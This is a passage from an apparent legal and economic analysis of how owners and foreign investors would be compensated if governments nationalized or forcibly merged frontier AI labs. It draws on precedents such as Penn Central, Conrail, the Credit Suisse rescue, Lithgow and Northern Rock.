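SpaceX has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of computing power, but Zinner points out that either side can soon leave. The agreements' fixed periods end in January and March 2027, after which either company can leave with 90 days' notice. SpaceX can therefore count on roughly $12 billion to $19 billion of revenue from December, at about $3.1 billion a month. It might use *Almota* to argue that a buyer would also pay for the likelihood that Anthropic would stay. That argument would help only if SpaceX first showed that the government had taken the contract.

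Broadcom owns shares in Anthropic and leases equipment to it. It is also a lender, because it has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of interest-bearing notes in place of rent. If a government took Anthropic's shares, the company would still have to repay those notes. If the government seized the leased equipment, it would have to compensate Broadcom as the owner. If another lender had a secured claim on chips that Anthropic owned, *Armstrong* would protect that claim too, but only up to the value of the chips.

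### Paying once for the same value

A strategic investor's shares and contracts can have separate value, so compensating it for both does not always mean paying twice. The risk of double payment depends on how the appraiser valued the shares.

Suppose a lab's future profits would be worth $100 billion to someone who owned every claim on them. A technology company owns a quarter of the lab's shares and also has a right to revenue worth $20 billion. That right leaves $80 billion for shareholders. The technology company should get $20 billion for the revenue right and $20 billion for its shares, and the other shareholders should get $60 billion. If the appraiser forgot to subtract the revenue right, the government would pay shareholders $100 billion and the technology company another $20 billion for the right, or $120 billion in all.

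This mistake is unlikely when the valuation is based on a listed share price or a recent funding round, because investors know that the lab owes the money. It is more likely when an appraiser forecasts OpenAI's profits or compares the company with others that have no such obligation. Courts often avoid a similar problem with land by valuing the whole property as if it had one owner, then dividing the money among the owner, tenants and lenders. The same method would work for Microsoft's revenue share and licence, since both reduce what OpenAI is worth to its shareholders.

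A single award based on OpenAI's value would not cover Microsoft's profits from selling it computing power through Azure, because those profits belong to Microsoft's own business. Any compensation for losing them would be an extra cost to the government. If the government wants one payment to settle the matter, it is therefore important that it take OpenAI's shares or keep the supply contracts.

A government that buys all of a lab's shares should not pay separately for contracts that benefit the lab. If Anthropic has a contract for cheap computing power, its share price already includes the saving, and a government that bought all the shares at that price would own the contract too.

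An investor may also have overpaid for its shares to win a supply contract. The chipmaker in the earlier example paid $10 billion for shares worth $6 billion and made $5 billion selling chips to the lab. If the government canceled the chip sales and had to compensate the chipmaker for them, the right total would be $11 billion, which is $6 billion for the shares and $5 billion for the sales. Using the price the chipmaker paid for its shares would raise the total to $15 billion, because $4 billion of that price was the cost of getting the contract. An appraiser should ask to see all of an investor's agreements with the lab before valuing any of them.

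The companies' own accounts can't settle these questions. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Amazon's and Anthropic's filings and found that their valuations of the same Anthropic notes differed by $15.7 billion. Those notes have since become shares with a market price, but private contracts will not have a market price.

Some investors could also gain from a takeover. Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces. If the state stopped selling Claude, those companies would lose their fees, but Google might win many of Anthropic's customers for its own models.

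The government probably could not deduct Google's gain from the price of its shares. In land cases, when the government takes part of a property, a benefit to the rest of it can reduce the payment, but Google's AI business and its Anthropic shares are separate assets. A public shareholder with the same number of shares would get the full market price, and Google should too.

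## Setting the terms of a forced merger

A government that orders several labs to combine can pay their owners in shares of the merged company. It then has to work out what the labs are worth relative to one another, which may be easier than valuing each of them in dollars. The number of new shares that an owner gets for each old one is called the exchange ratio. Suppose that three labs merge, and that the merged company issues one share for every $100 of value its owners bring in:

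| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | $900 billion | $600 billion | $300 billion |
| Old shares | 9 billion | 3 billion | 6 billion |
| Price of an old share | $100 | $200 | $50 |
| Exchange ratio | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Owners' part of the merged company | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Their part if all three labs are really worth a third as much | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Their part if a tribunal halves only Lab B's value | 60% | 20% | 20% |

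If investors have overpriced all three labs by the same factor, the split of the merged company does not change. But a mistake about one lab moves money between the owners. If the merged company is worth $1,800 billion, halving Lab B's valuation costs its owners $240 billion. Lab A's owners gain $180 billion of that and Lab C's owners gain $60 billion. The Treasury neither gains nor loses, so disputes over the valuations would mostly be between the owners.

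Doubts about AGI, however, would change the fair split, because some labs' value depends on AGI more than others'. Suppose hopes of AGI account for half of Lab A's value, three-quarters of Lab B's and a third of Lab C's. Without those hopes, the labs would be worth $450 billion, $150 billion and $200 billion, and the fair split would shift from 50, 33 and 17 percent to 56, 19 and 25 percent. Lab B's owners would therefore argue that AGI is close, while Lab C's owners would argue that it is unlikely.

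The tribunal would also have to value every lab on the same date and count shares in the same way. Anthropic was worth $1.58 trillion or $2.18 trillion on December 3, depending on the share count. OpenAI's March valuation was $852 billion, and its asking price was $1.25 trillion. If the two merged, Anthropic's owners would get between 56 and 72 percent of the merged company, depending on which figures the tribunal used. If that company were worth $3 trillion, the difference would be about $480 billion.

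A merger in stages, like Belfield's proposed partnership, could also change the split. If Lab C stayed out at first, could not get chips and lost half its value before joining, its owners would receive 9 percent instead of 17. They could cite *Reynolds* to argue that a court should ignore a loss in value that the government's project caused.

Dollar values matter again once anyone invests cash. If the government invests $450 billion in the merged company at the values in the table, it should get 20 percent. If the three labs are worth only $600 billion together, it should get 43 percent.

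### The gain from ending competition

A merged company might be worth more than its parts, because it could do one training run instead of three and would have no close rival to undercut its prices. Suppose the three labs are worth $1,800 billion separately and $2,100 billion together. If the old owners hold all the shares, they get the whole $300 billion gain, part of which would come from customers paying higher prices.

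Congress could instead give the Treasury a seventh of the new shares. The old owners' six-sevenths would still be worth $1,800 billion, and under *Miller* they would struggle to claim an increase that came from the government's project. But if the merger produced no gain, they would lose about $257 billion to the Treasury.

American regulators once committed the expected gains from a merger before the companies had realized them. When the Pennsylvania and New York Central railroads asked to merge, they expected to save more than $80 million a year within about eight years, a gain worth roughly $1 billion. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, approved the merger on condition that the new company, Penn Central, also take over the New Haven, a bankrupt railroad that carried about 30,000 commuters a day to New York City. Penn Central began operating in February 1968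 and took over the New Haven on the last day of that year.

The price was still in dispute when the case reached the US Supreme Court as the *New Haven Inclusion Cases* (1970). The commission had first valued the New Haven's assets at $125 million, then raised the figure to $140.6 million after two courts thought it was too low. When the courts reviewed the new figure, their own valuations differed by $28 million. All of these valuations were estimates of what the assets would fetch if the railroad closed and sold them piece by piece. The New Haven's bondholders also wanted about $55 million for the railroad's value as a going concern. The Court refused because the bondholders could not price the land as if the railroad were closing and everything else as if it were still running.

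Penn Central had the opposite complaint, that it was paying a break-up price for a railroad it had to keep running at a loss. The Court did not find this unfair, because Penn Central had expected to gain nearly $1 billion from the merger. A government could use the same reasoning to require merged AI labs to take in a weaker developer, or supply public services cheaply, in return for permission to stop competing.

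The bondholders' larger problem was the form of payment. They received 950,000 Penn Central shares, which the commission valued at $87.50 each, or $83.1 million in total. The shares closed at about $63 on the day of the transfer, so they were worth about $60 million. A lower court kept the $87.50 valuation, reasoning that savings from the merger would eventually raise the share price. It also ordered Penn Central to pay the bondholders any remaining difference in cash in 1978, unless the shares had reached $87.50 for five consecutive trading days before then.

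Penn Central filed for bankruptcy on June 21, 1970, eight days before the Supreme Court ruled. The Court wrote that it would have accepted the lower court's plan on the evidence available at the time, but that the plan might now be "wholly unrealistic", and it sent the question of payment back. If a merged company fails, it may be unable to keep a promise to make up a fall in its own share price, just when shareholders most need the money. AI investors could therefore rely on such a promise only if the Treasury made it.

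### Conrail

Penn Central was the largest of eight bankrupt railroads in the Northeast and Midwest, and ordinary bankruptcy law offered no way to combine them into a single network. The Regional Rail Reorganization Act of 1973 created both a government corporation to plan a smaller network and a new company, Conrail, to run it. A Special Court would order the bankrupt railroads to hand over the property named in the plan, and would decide only afterwards whether the payment was fair.

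The payment consisted of Conrail securities and up to $500 million of government-backed debt. Under the US Code's *Title 45*, the old railroads received common stock and "series B" preferred stock, while the government corporation received debt and "series A" preferred stock. If Conrail failed, the government's claims would be paid before the railroads'.

Penn Central's creditors argued that the government owed them cash, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Connecticut Gen. Ins. Corp. v. United States Ry. Ass'n* (1974). The US Supreme Court ruled against them 7–2 in the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974). The Act did not mention a right to sue the United States for more money, but the Court held that Congress had not taken away the general right to do so. If the securities turned out to be worth less than the constitutional minimum,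 the railroads could therefore claim the difference in cash. This assured the creditors of eventually receiving fair value with interest, and it allowed the government to take the property before the price was settled.

The Court upheld the Act as a bankruptcy law, so it did not decide whether a government that uses eminent domain can pay entirely in securities. It did find it "extremely questionable" that the whole price would have to be in cash. Congress could not use its bankruptcy power to merge healthy AI labs, so a court would have to decide whether securities alone are enough. *Horne* suggests that shares in a merged lab, like the raisin growers' claim on future proceeds, could count toward the compensation, and that the government would owe the rest.

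In 1976, Congress added a guarantee called "certificates of value", backed by the full faith and credit of the United States under *45 USC 746*. A certificate paid the value of the property on April 1, 1976, the day it changed hands, plus 8 percent interest a year, minus the value of the railroad's Conrail securities at the time of payment. For property worth $100, the guaranteed amount would be $147 after five years. If the securities were then worth $40, the certificate would pay $107.

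The compensation now depended on the property's 1976 value. Conrail's stock was worthless, so the certificates would have to cover the whole amount. Eizenstat and White (1980) told President Carter in a memo, *Proposed Settlement of Penn Central Litigation*, that the government had first valued Penn Central's property at about $500 million, while the company demanded about $12 billion. The case had been in the Special Court for nearly five years and was costing the government about $20 million a year, and nobody expected a final decision until the mid-1980s.

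Background papers attached to the memo explain why the two sides settled. The government's lawyers thought the court was more likely to choose a figure above $1.5 billion than below it. They also thought Penn Central would refuse anything under about $1.36 billion, the amount it needed to redeem all the securities it had issued in its own reorganization. The company was about to buy another business and wanted to settle first.

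The two sides announced a settlement on November 17, 1980, at $1.46 billion in 1976 value, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *1980 briefing for President Carter on the proposed Penn Central settlement*. Before interest, the settlement was about three times the government's opening figure and an eighth of Penn Central's. Based on the memo's figures, interest would add 44 percent, bringing the total to about $2.1 billion. Thompson (1985), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, put the cost of all the bankrupt railroads' property at about $3 billion.

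Penn Central also agreed to hand over its Conrail stock for nothing. Conrail made its first profit in 1981, and the government sold it to the public in 1987. The sale raised $1.9 billion according to Conrail, or $1.65 billion according to a list in the Los Angeles Times (1987). Penn Central probably lost little by giving up the stock. If it had waited, any value in the shares would have reduced the payment on its certificates by the same amount, and by 1987 the guarantee would have grown to about $3.4 billion, more than the whole sale raised. The recovery was expensive. The US Congress found that the government had put more than $7 billion into the region's railroads. Conrail also cut its staff from about 100,000 to about 40,000, according to Thompson.

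### Caps, votes and cash for dissenters

Congress might cap what private owners can earn from the merged company, so that the public gets most of the profits if it develops AGI. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Even a cap that looks generous can greatly reduce what the owners' shares are worth today. Suppose the illustrative lab's owners may never receive more than $4 trillion, over four times the lab's current value. The cap applies only in the top outcome, where they would otherwise receive $10 trillion, but it reduces the current value of their shares from $0.92 trillion to $0.62 trillion. If capped shares were their only compensation, the owners could claim the $0.3 trillion difference.

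Taking away investors' votes may cost less. Anthropic's nonvoting shares sold for the same price as its voting ones, perhaps because the founders and the trust would control the company anyway. But votes would matter more to investors if the government could use its own votes to make the company issue it new shares or sell services to the state at a loss. Congress could take away private holders' votes on ordinary matters but let them veto such steps. Under the 1973 Act, Conrail's shareholders would have gained full voting control once government-backed loans fell below half of its debts.

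Some owners would rather have cash than shares in a company they never chose. Ordinary company law often lets them get it through appraisal rights. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, a shareholder who opposes a merger can sometimes ask a court to set the fair value of the shares and make the company pay it in cash. That value excludes any gain from the merger itself. Shareholders usually do not have this right when they swap listed shares for other listed shares, because they can sell in the market instead. If OpenAI were still private, its shareholders might therefore have appraisal rights in a merger with Anthropic while Anthropic's had none.

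Congress could override these rights. In *Schwabacher v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court held that dissenting shareholders could not use state law to demand more once the railroad regulator had approved a merger's terms. A brief by the US Department of Justice cites the case for the rule that the regulator had to consider whether the terms were just and reasonable to shareholders. The Takings Clause would still protect AI investors if their new shares were worth less than their old ones.

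A general right to cash would remove much of the advantage of paying in shares. If owners holding a third of the three labs' combined value chose cash, the merged company would have to raise $600 billion. If all three labs were overpriced, nearly everyone would choose cash, because the court-ordered price would be higher than the value of the new shares. A right to sell the shares on the market is more practical, provided the merged company is listed and owners can sell as soon as they receive them.

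### If the merged company must put safety first

A government might merge the labs because it wants them to slow down. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a centralized project, a board could stop the training of a new model, developers would have to show that the model was safe before each new stage, and the project could abandon AGI. Shares in such a project would be a very different investment from shares in a lab free to compete.

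Suppose the three labs are worth $1,800 billion, and a duty to put safety before profit would reduce the merged company's value to $1,100 billion. If the merger law includes that duty, the owners receive shares worth $1,100 billion and can claim the other $700 billion as compensation. If Congress adds the duty a year later, the owners have already received shares worth the full $1,800 billion, and their loss looks like the effect of regulation, for which governments seldom have to pay. The government would so have a reason to merge the labs first and add the duty later. *Reynolds* suggests that a court could treat the two steps as one if officials had planned both from the start, but the owners would have to prove that they had.

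The government could reply that it was free to impose safety rules on the separate labs without compensation. If those rules would have reduced the labs' combined value to $1,500 billion, it would offer $400 billion instead of $700 billion. It might make the same argument about a ban on large training runs, and the argument has the same weakness in both cases.

A safety duty would also make it harder to describe the merged company as private. In 1974, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that Conrail was an arm of the government, even though the government appointed some of its directors. The Court reasoned partly that those directors had the same duty as the others, to run Conrail at a profit for its shareholders. If the government chose most of a merged lab's board and told it to put safety first, a court would be more likely to conclude that the state had taken the labs.

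The fairest approach would be to write the duty into the merger law and value the new shares on the assumption that it applies. The exchange ratios would change only if the duty hurt some labs more than others. Owners would also know what they were getting before deciding whether to sell.

### How far rescues can guide a merger of healthy labs

The takeover of Credit Suisse shows how long disputes can last when officials settle a merger in a weekend. On March 19, 2023, after customers withdrew huge sums, the Swiss authorities arranged for its rival UBS to buy the bank for about 3 billion Swiss francs. Shareholders received one UBS share for every 22.48 of their own, which made each Credit Suisse share worth about 0.76 francs, down from 1.86 francs at the market close two days earlier. An emergency decree let the banks merge without a shareholder vote.

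Some bondholders did worse than the shareholders, although lenders are normally repaid first. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, wiped out about 16 billion francs of bonds designed to absorb losses in a crisis. UBS then reported an accounting gain of about $29 billion, because the book value of the net assets it acquired was far more than it had paid. That gain included most of the bonds' face value, though UBS also took on large risks that it could only estimate in its accounts.

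Former shareholders sued in Zurich for a better exchange ratio, and thousands of bondholders challenged the write-off. In October 2025, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled that FINMA's write-off order was unlawful, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the bond contracts' conditions for a write-off had not arisen. The court did not decide whether the bondholders would get their money back, and FINMA said it would appeal.

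Officials in a rescue can argue that the owners would otherwise have received little or nothing. The New Haven was losing money every year, Penn Central could not reorganize under ordinary law, and Credit Suisse might not have opened the following Monday. Anthropic is in no such trouble. Without a merger, its owners could have kept what they had, so a government could not use that argument to justify a poor exchange ratio. The rescues would be a much better guide to the terms if a lab were close to collapse.

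Britain's railway mergers of 1921 are closer in this respect, because many of the companies were still paying dividends. They could negotiate terms among themselves, and a tribunal settled the terms when they could not agree. But investors could judge those railways by decades of earnings, which no AI lab has.

Conrail is most useful as a model for AI labs because the government combined the railroads first and settled the compensation later. It needed them running under one plan in 1976 and could not wait for a court to choose between $500 million and $12 billion. A law merging AI labs could have the new company issue most of its shares at once, based on provisional exchange ratios, and hold back the rest until a tribunal had settled the final ratios. In the three-lab example, the merged company might issue 90 percent of its shares immediately and keep 10 percent to correct mistakes. That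 would not cover the error in the table, which moved 13 percent of the company away from Lab B's owners, so the amount held back would depend on how far apart the experts' estimates were.

Copying Conrail's guarantee would be much riskier. The Penn Central settlement cost less than 0.5 percent of a year's federal spending. If the Treasury guaranteed the value of a merged lab worth $3 trillion and the shares fell by a third, it would owe $1 trillion. The guarantee would also give investors a minimum value for their shares, which they never had before. If the Treasury promised the illustrative lab's owners that their shares would be worth at least $0.92 trillion in five years, it would have to pay them $0.82 trillion in the bottom outcome, which has a 50 percent probability. At a 15 percent discount rate, that promise would be worth about $0.2 trillion today. A narrower guarantee would cover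 only the difference between the old and new shares' values on the day of the exchange, and leave investors with the ordinary risk that AI is less profitable than they hoped.

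## Handling foreign investors and companies outside the United States

A foreign shareholder in a US lab can rely on the Takings Clause much as an American can. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protected a Russian company whose contracts for two ships the government had requisitioned during the First World War, even though the United States did not recognize the Soviet government. SoftBank would therefore start with the same claim over its OpenAI shares as an American pension fund would. Some foreign investors also have rights under international law, which would matter most if American courts awarded them too little. Different rules apply when the property is abroad, as with Google DeepMind's London base.

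### Full payment or "appropriate" payment

In 1938, Mexico was dividing large farms, some owned by Americans, among its peasants, and had just nationalized foreign oil companies. The US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, told Mexico that a government could take foreigners' property only if it made "prompt, adequate and effective" payment. Under this standard, now called the Hull formula, the government must pay without undue delay, in full, and in money the owner can use and take abroad. Mexico replied that international law did not require immediate payment for a general redistribution of land, and that foreigners could not expect better treatment than Mexicans.

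Many newly independent states later took Mexico's side. In 1962, the United Nations General Assembly called for "appropriate" compensation, and in 1974 it added that a state could consider its own laws and any circumstances it thought relevant. A government using that standard might deduct past subsidies from the price of an AI lab, or spread the payments over decades. But the 1974 resolution is not binding, and most investment treaties use the Hull formula, so the disagreement matters mainly where no treaty applies.

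### Which foreign holders could sue the United States

Many investment treaties let an investor from one country sue the other country's government before a panel of arbitrators instead of in its courts. Most large foreign investors in American AI companies do not have this right.

| Investor | Home country | Has invested in | Can it take the United States to arbitration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIC | Singapore | Anthropic | Yes, under the 2004 trade agreement |
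| SK Telecom | South Korea | Anthropic | Yes, but the United States can defeat the claim by invoking security |
| SoftBank | Japan | OpenAI | No, though Japan could bring a case itself |
| MGX | United Arab Emirates | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | No |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Anthropic and xAI | No |

The US–South Korea agreement took effect in March 2012. Its investment chapter, in the International Trade Administration's *Investment* (2023), provides that neither country may "expropriate or nationalize a covered investment either directly or indirectly" unless it acts for a public purpose, without discrimination and with due process, and pays "prompt, adequate, and effective compensation". The payment must equal the investment's fair market value immediately before the taking, plus interest, and must ignore any change in value caused by news of the takeover getting out. American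 courts apply a similar rule.

The payment must also be "fully realizable and freely transferable". If the United States merged Anthropic with another lab and gave SK Telecom new shares it could not sell, those shares would probably not satisfy the treaty.

Under the agreement, shares count as investments and state-owned companies count as investors. Expected gains alone do not count as investments, and neither do claims for payment that arise only from selling goods. A Korean memory chip manufacturer that lost orders because the US government took over a lab would therefore have little to claim.

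A restriction on training would probably not qualify as a taking either. Under an annex, arbitrators must weigh much the same factors as American courts do under *Penn Central*, and nondiscriminatory rules to protect safety or public health are expropriations only in rare circumstances.

An investor challenging Senator Sanders's equity tax as an expropriation would have to follow a different procedure. A tax that targets particular taxpayers is more likely to count as an expropriation than one that applies generally, but the investor must first refer the question to the tax authorities of both countries. If a US Treasury official and a South Korean finance official agree within 180 days that the tax is not an expropriation, the investor cannot bring an expropriation claim. SK Telecom would therefore need the South Korean official to withhold that agreement.

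Mason, an American hedge fund, used the agreement to win compensation over a merger. In 2015, two companies in the Samsung group, Samsung C&T and Cheil Industries, merged at an exchange ratio that Mason thought undervalued its Samsung C&T shares. South Korean officials had pressed the state pension fund, a large shareholder, to vote in favor. In 2024, arbitrators awarded Mason about $32 million, finding that South Korea had failed to give it the minimum standard of treatment the agreement requires. A Korean shareholder in an American lab might bring a similar claim if American officials had secretly influenced the exchange ratio in a forced merger. However, the United States had won every investor claim against it that arbitrators had decided by March 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the U.S.-South Korea Free Trade Agreement (KORUS FTA)*.

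#### The security exception

A government that nationalized an AI lab would very likely cite national security as the reason. The agreement allows each country to take measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. A footnote in the International Trade Administration's *Exceptions* (2023) adds that if a country invokes this exception in an arbitration, the arbitrators "shall find that the exception applies". The United States could therefore defeat SK Telecom's treaty claim by invoking the exception, although SK Telecom could still sue under the Takings Clause.

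Such a clause has worked for Colombia, which seized a half-built property development near Medellín, alleging links to drug trafficking. American investors sued under the US–Colombia trade agreement, and in 2024 the arbitrators rejected their claims after Colombia invoked an almost identical exception.

GIC's position is better, because the Singapore agreement lacks that footnote. The agreement's exception also covers measures a country "considers necessary", but arbitrators could still ask whether a security interest was really at stake. *Self-Judging Security Exception Clause as a Kind of Carte Blanche* calls similar wording in the agreement between the European Union and Japan only partly self-judging, because the government decides what is necessary but a tribunal can assess the security interest. Few arbitrators would doubt that frontier AI affects national security, so GIC's advantage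 may be small.

#### Japan and the Gulf states

Japan's 1953 treaty with the United States requires prompt payment of just compensation, representing the full equivalent of the property, but does not let investors sue. Japan would have to take up SoftBank's case at the International Court of Justice, and SoftBank would normally have to try the American courts first.

The security exception in the 1953 treaty covers measures "necessary" for security, rather than those a government considers necessary. The International Court has held that it can judge for itself whether a measure meets that kind of test. SoftBank's legal protection is therefore stronger than SK Telecom's in one respect, but it depends on Japan being willing to sue its main ally. Such cases are also slow. Italy requisitioned an American-owned factory in Palermo in 1968, and the Court did not rule on the American claim, in Italy's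 favor, until 1989.

Neither kind of treaty covers MGX or the Qatar Investment Authority. Their governments could complain through diplomatic channels and rely on customary international law, the unwritten rules that states treat as binding, but they could not make the United States accept arbitration. The funds could try to get treaty protection by investing through a subsidiary in another country. The South Korean agreement limits this by letting the United States deny protection to a foreign-owned company with no substantial business in South Korea.

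### How arbitrators value profits nobody has earned yet

Arbitrators have often refused to award expected profits in cases over new businesses. Metalclad, an American company, built a hazardous waste landfill in Mexico, but local authorities stopped the company from operating it. Metalclad asked for about $90 million based on a forecast of the landfill's profits. In 2000, the arbitrators awarded about $16.7 million, close to what Metalclad had spent, because the landfill had no record of earnings.

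*Tethyan Copper v. Pakistan* (2019) reached the opposite result. Tethyan, an Australian company owned by the mining groups Barrick Gold and Antofagasta, had spent roughly $220 million exploring a copper and gold deposit at Reko Diq in Pakistan. In 2011, the provincial government refused it a mining lease. The arbitrators valued the mine by discounted cash flow, although nobody had built it, and awarded about $4.1 billion plus roughly $1.75 billion in interest. The total was nearly as large as the $6 billion loan the International Monetary Fund had approved for Pakistan that month. The parties later settled, and Barrick returned to develop the mine with Pakistani partners.

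The arbitrators were willing to use a forecast because they had good evidence for one. Tethyan had drilled the deposit and completed a detailed feasibility study, and copper and gold have world prices. The arbitrators also reduced the forecast cash flows for particular risks instead of relying on one high discount rate.

A data center with a signed ten-year customer contract is fairly similar to the mine in *Tethyan*, but profits from AGI are not comparable because AGI has no reserves to measure and no market price. A tribunal valuing OpenAI could cite *Tethyan* to justify forecasting revenue from existing products. An expert who wanted to include $10 trillion from AGI would need better evidence, such as the price independent investors had recently paid for shares in the company.

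*Tethyan* could help investors more on permits. The arbitrators valued the mine as if Pakistan had granted the lease, because the refusal was the wrong they were compensating. A foreign investor with a treaty claim would therefore be more likely than an American owner to defeat the *Fuller* argument about a ban on training, but only if the refusal of permission had itself broken the treaty.

### Taking Google DeepMind in Britain

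Britain and the United States have no investment treaty, so Alphabet could not seek treaty arbitration if Britain nationalized Google DeepMind's British company. It could sue in the British courts under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property, and then apply to the European Court of Human Rights. Britain remained a party to the convention after it left the European Union.

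#### The 1977 nationalizations

The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Lithgow and Others v. The United Kingdom* (1986). In 1977, Britain nationalized 31 aircraft and shipbuilding companies. It paid for listed shares at their average weekly price between September 1, 1973 and February 28, 1974, the day of the election that brought Labour to power. For unlisted shares, the parties had to estimate what they would have sold for on the stock exchange in those six months.

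If a share averaged £1.00 in the reference period, the owner received £1.00 for it, whether it was worth £1.50 or £0.60 when the state took it. Between early 1974 and mid-1977, British shares rose about 40 percent overall and consumer prices rose more than 80 percent, but the formula didn't adjust for either. It also left out any premium for control, which the owners said averaged 34 percent in private takeovers. The owners of the shipbuilder Brooke Marine claimed £4.5 million and settled for £1.8 million. The Conservative government elected in 1979 agreed that the terms had been grossly unfair to some companies but kept them, because many people had already traded shares on the basis of those terms.

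The Strasbourg court found no violation. It said compensation must be reasonably related to the property's value, but that economic reform can justify paying less than the full market price. It would overrule a legislature only if the terms were "manifestly without reasonable foundation". A government nationalizing a whole industry needed one formula fixed in advance, and an early reference period kept fear of nationalization from distorting the price. The state had also taken the risk that the companies would lose value.

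With the same delay, compensation for Anthropic's owners would be based on its valuation of about $4 billion in mid-2023, roughly three and a half years before its shares reached $2.18 trillion in total. The owners would receive about 0.2 percent of the current value. Even a court that gave the legislature a lot of freedom would struggle to call that reasonably related to what they had lost. A reference period a few months old would be much easier to defend.

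Alphabet might also be entitled to more compensation than a British owner would be. The court held that the convention's reference to "general principles of international law" protects only foreigners, partly because they have no vote in the country that takes their property. Alphabet could therefore argue for full payment under the Hull formula, while British shareholders in a nationalized AI start-up could not. If Alphabet held its DeepMind shares through another British company, however, the government could argue that the owner was not foreign.

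#### Northern Rock

Britain paid nothing for the shares of Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that depended on emergency loans from the Bank of England after its depositors rushed to withdraw their money in September 2007. The government nationalized the bank in February 2008. The law required the valuer to assume that the state had withdrawn all its financial help and would give no more. The Inner Temple Library's *Northern Rock Applicants v Caldwell and another* (2011) summarizes a later ruling that he therefore had to assume the bank had sold assets to repay the state just before nationalization. He valued the shares at zero, and the Upper Tribunal upheld that figure in *Northern Rock Applicants v Andrew Caldwell and HM Treasury* (2011).

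Shareholders had argued that the bank was solvent and only short of cash, and that the assumption therefore let the state take something valuable for nothing. The Court of Appeal rejected their challenge to the law in *SRM Global* in 2009. According to Maitland Chambers' summary of *SRM Global Master Fund LP v Treasury Commisioners* (2009), no private buyer would take the bank unless the government kept supporting it and bore the risk of default. The judges thought the assumption fitted the conditions on which a central bank lends to banks in trouble, which are meant to protect the financial system rather than shareholders. The European Court of Human Rights declared the shareholders' complaint inadmissible in *Grainger and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2012).

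A similar assumption could wipe out the owners of an AI company that relied on state loans. Suppose a lab's assets would fetch $80 billion in an orderly sale and it owes the government $30 billion, so its shares are worth about $50 billion. If it had to repay the loan at once and a rushed sale raised only 40 percent of the assets' value, or $32 billion, the shares would be worth $2 billion, and at 35 percent they would be worth nothing.

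The assumption would make little difference to a lab that, like Anthropic, could raise the $30 billion privately. A government might try to stretch the word "support" to cover public contracts or access to scarce chips, but that would be harder to justify, because buying a lab's services at a normal price does not rescue its shareholders.

#### Forced sales and the rest of Europe

Britain can also make an owner sell to someone else. The government ordered an investment group to sell Upp, a broadband start-up, because Russia might put pressure on the group's ultimate owners. The group had invested £143.7 million. It said bidders offered less because they knew it had to sell, and asked the government to pay the difference between the sale price and fair market value. In *L1T FM Holdings Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), the Court of Appeal refused, partly because the group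 had been free to choose among acceptable buyers and keep the proceeds. The court distinguished the order from a classic nationalization, so the ruling would not let Britain take DeepMind for itself at a forced-sale price.

The law behind that order, the National Security and Investment Act 2021, applies only when someone has gained control of a company or asset since November 12, 2020. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so Britain could not force a sale because of that purchase. But if the US government took over Alphabet's AI unit, it would also gain control of DeepMind, and Britain could probably review that change and block it or impose conditions.

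National constitutions elsewhere in Europe can set stricter compensation standards than the European Court of Human Rights. In January 1982, France's Constitutional Council struck down the compensation formula in a law nationalizing banks and industrial groups, and parliament passed a more generous version the next month. A French takeover of Mistral, the country's leading AI developer, would have to meet the same constitutional standard. When European Union law applies to a taking, it also entitles owners to fair compensation in good time.

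### Paying for a project that several states share

A state can normally take only property on its own territory. If Congress nationalized OpenAI, the United States would acquire any contracts OpenAI has to use the data center campus that the Emirati company G42 is building in Abu Dhabi, but not the campus itself. A state can gain control of a company's foreign assets by taking the parent company's shares. Spain nationalized the Rumasa business group in 1983, and its sherry company then sued in England to recover its trademarks from a company linked to the former owners. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, let the case proceed because the sherry company still owned its claims and only its shareholder had changed.

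In a joint project like Belfield's, the state that took the property would owe compensation. If the United States seized Anthropic and handed it to an international body, Anthropic's shareholders would have a claim against the United States, even if Britain and Japan shared control of the body. If Britain took DeepMind's British company for the same project, Britain would owe its owner. Members could agree to share the cost, but the owners would keep their claim against the state that seized their property.

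The choice of formula would matter a great deal, because nearly all the expensive companies are American. Suppose the United States, Japan and Britain buy a lab in California for $2,000 billion:

| Who pays | United States | Japan | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state where the company is | $2,000 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Each in proportion to its economy (about 30:4:4) | $1,580 billion | $210 billion | $210 billion |
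| Each in proportion to its planned use (60:20:20) | $1,200 billion | $400 billion | $400 billion |

International projects have used versions of the last two rules. Members of CERN, the European physics laboratory, contribute roughly in line with national income. Intelsat, the satellite organization founded in 1964, eventually based each member's investment share on how much it used the satellites, and adjusted the shares as use changed. Basing shares on use would be fair for an AI project if members mainly wanted computing power. It would work less well if they joined for safety, since a country that hardly used the models would still benefit if the project prevented a disaster.

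Japan and Britain would also notice that the United States could tax the payout. If American shareholders made $1,000 billion in taxable gains and paid 20 percent, the US Treasury would get back $200 billion. The members could agree to subtract this and divide the remaining $1,800 billion. At 30:4:4, that would reduce Britain's part from about $210 billion to about $190 billion, which is still more than a tenth of the British government's annual spending.

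Some members might already own part of the lab through a state fund. If Singapore joined and owed $25 billion, and its state fund GIC held shares worth $20 billion, Singapore could contribute the shares and pay the other $5 billion in cash. That would also remove a potential treaty claim. Private investors should not have to wait for every member to contribute, so the state that takes the company should pay them in full and then collect from its partners.

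## Choosing who sets the price and how to pay it

In the United States, Congress can propose a price for an AI lab, but courts decide whether that price is just. Owners can seldom delay a takeover while they dispute the price, so the government may control a lab for years before it knows the full cost. Paying $0.92 trillion for the illustrative lab would have increased the federal deficit for 2026 by almost half.

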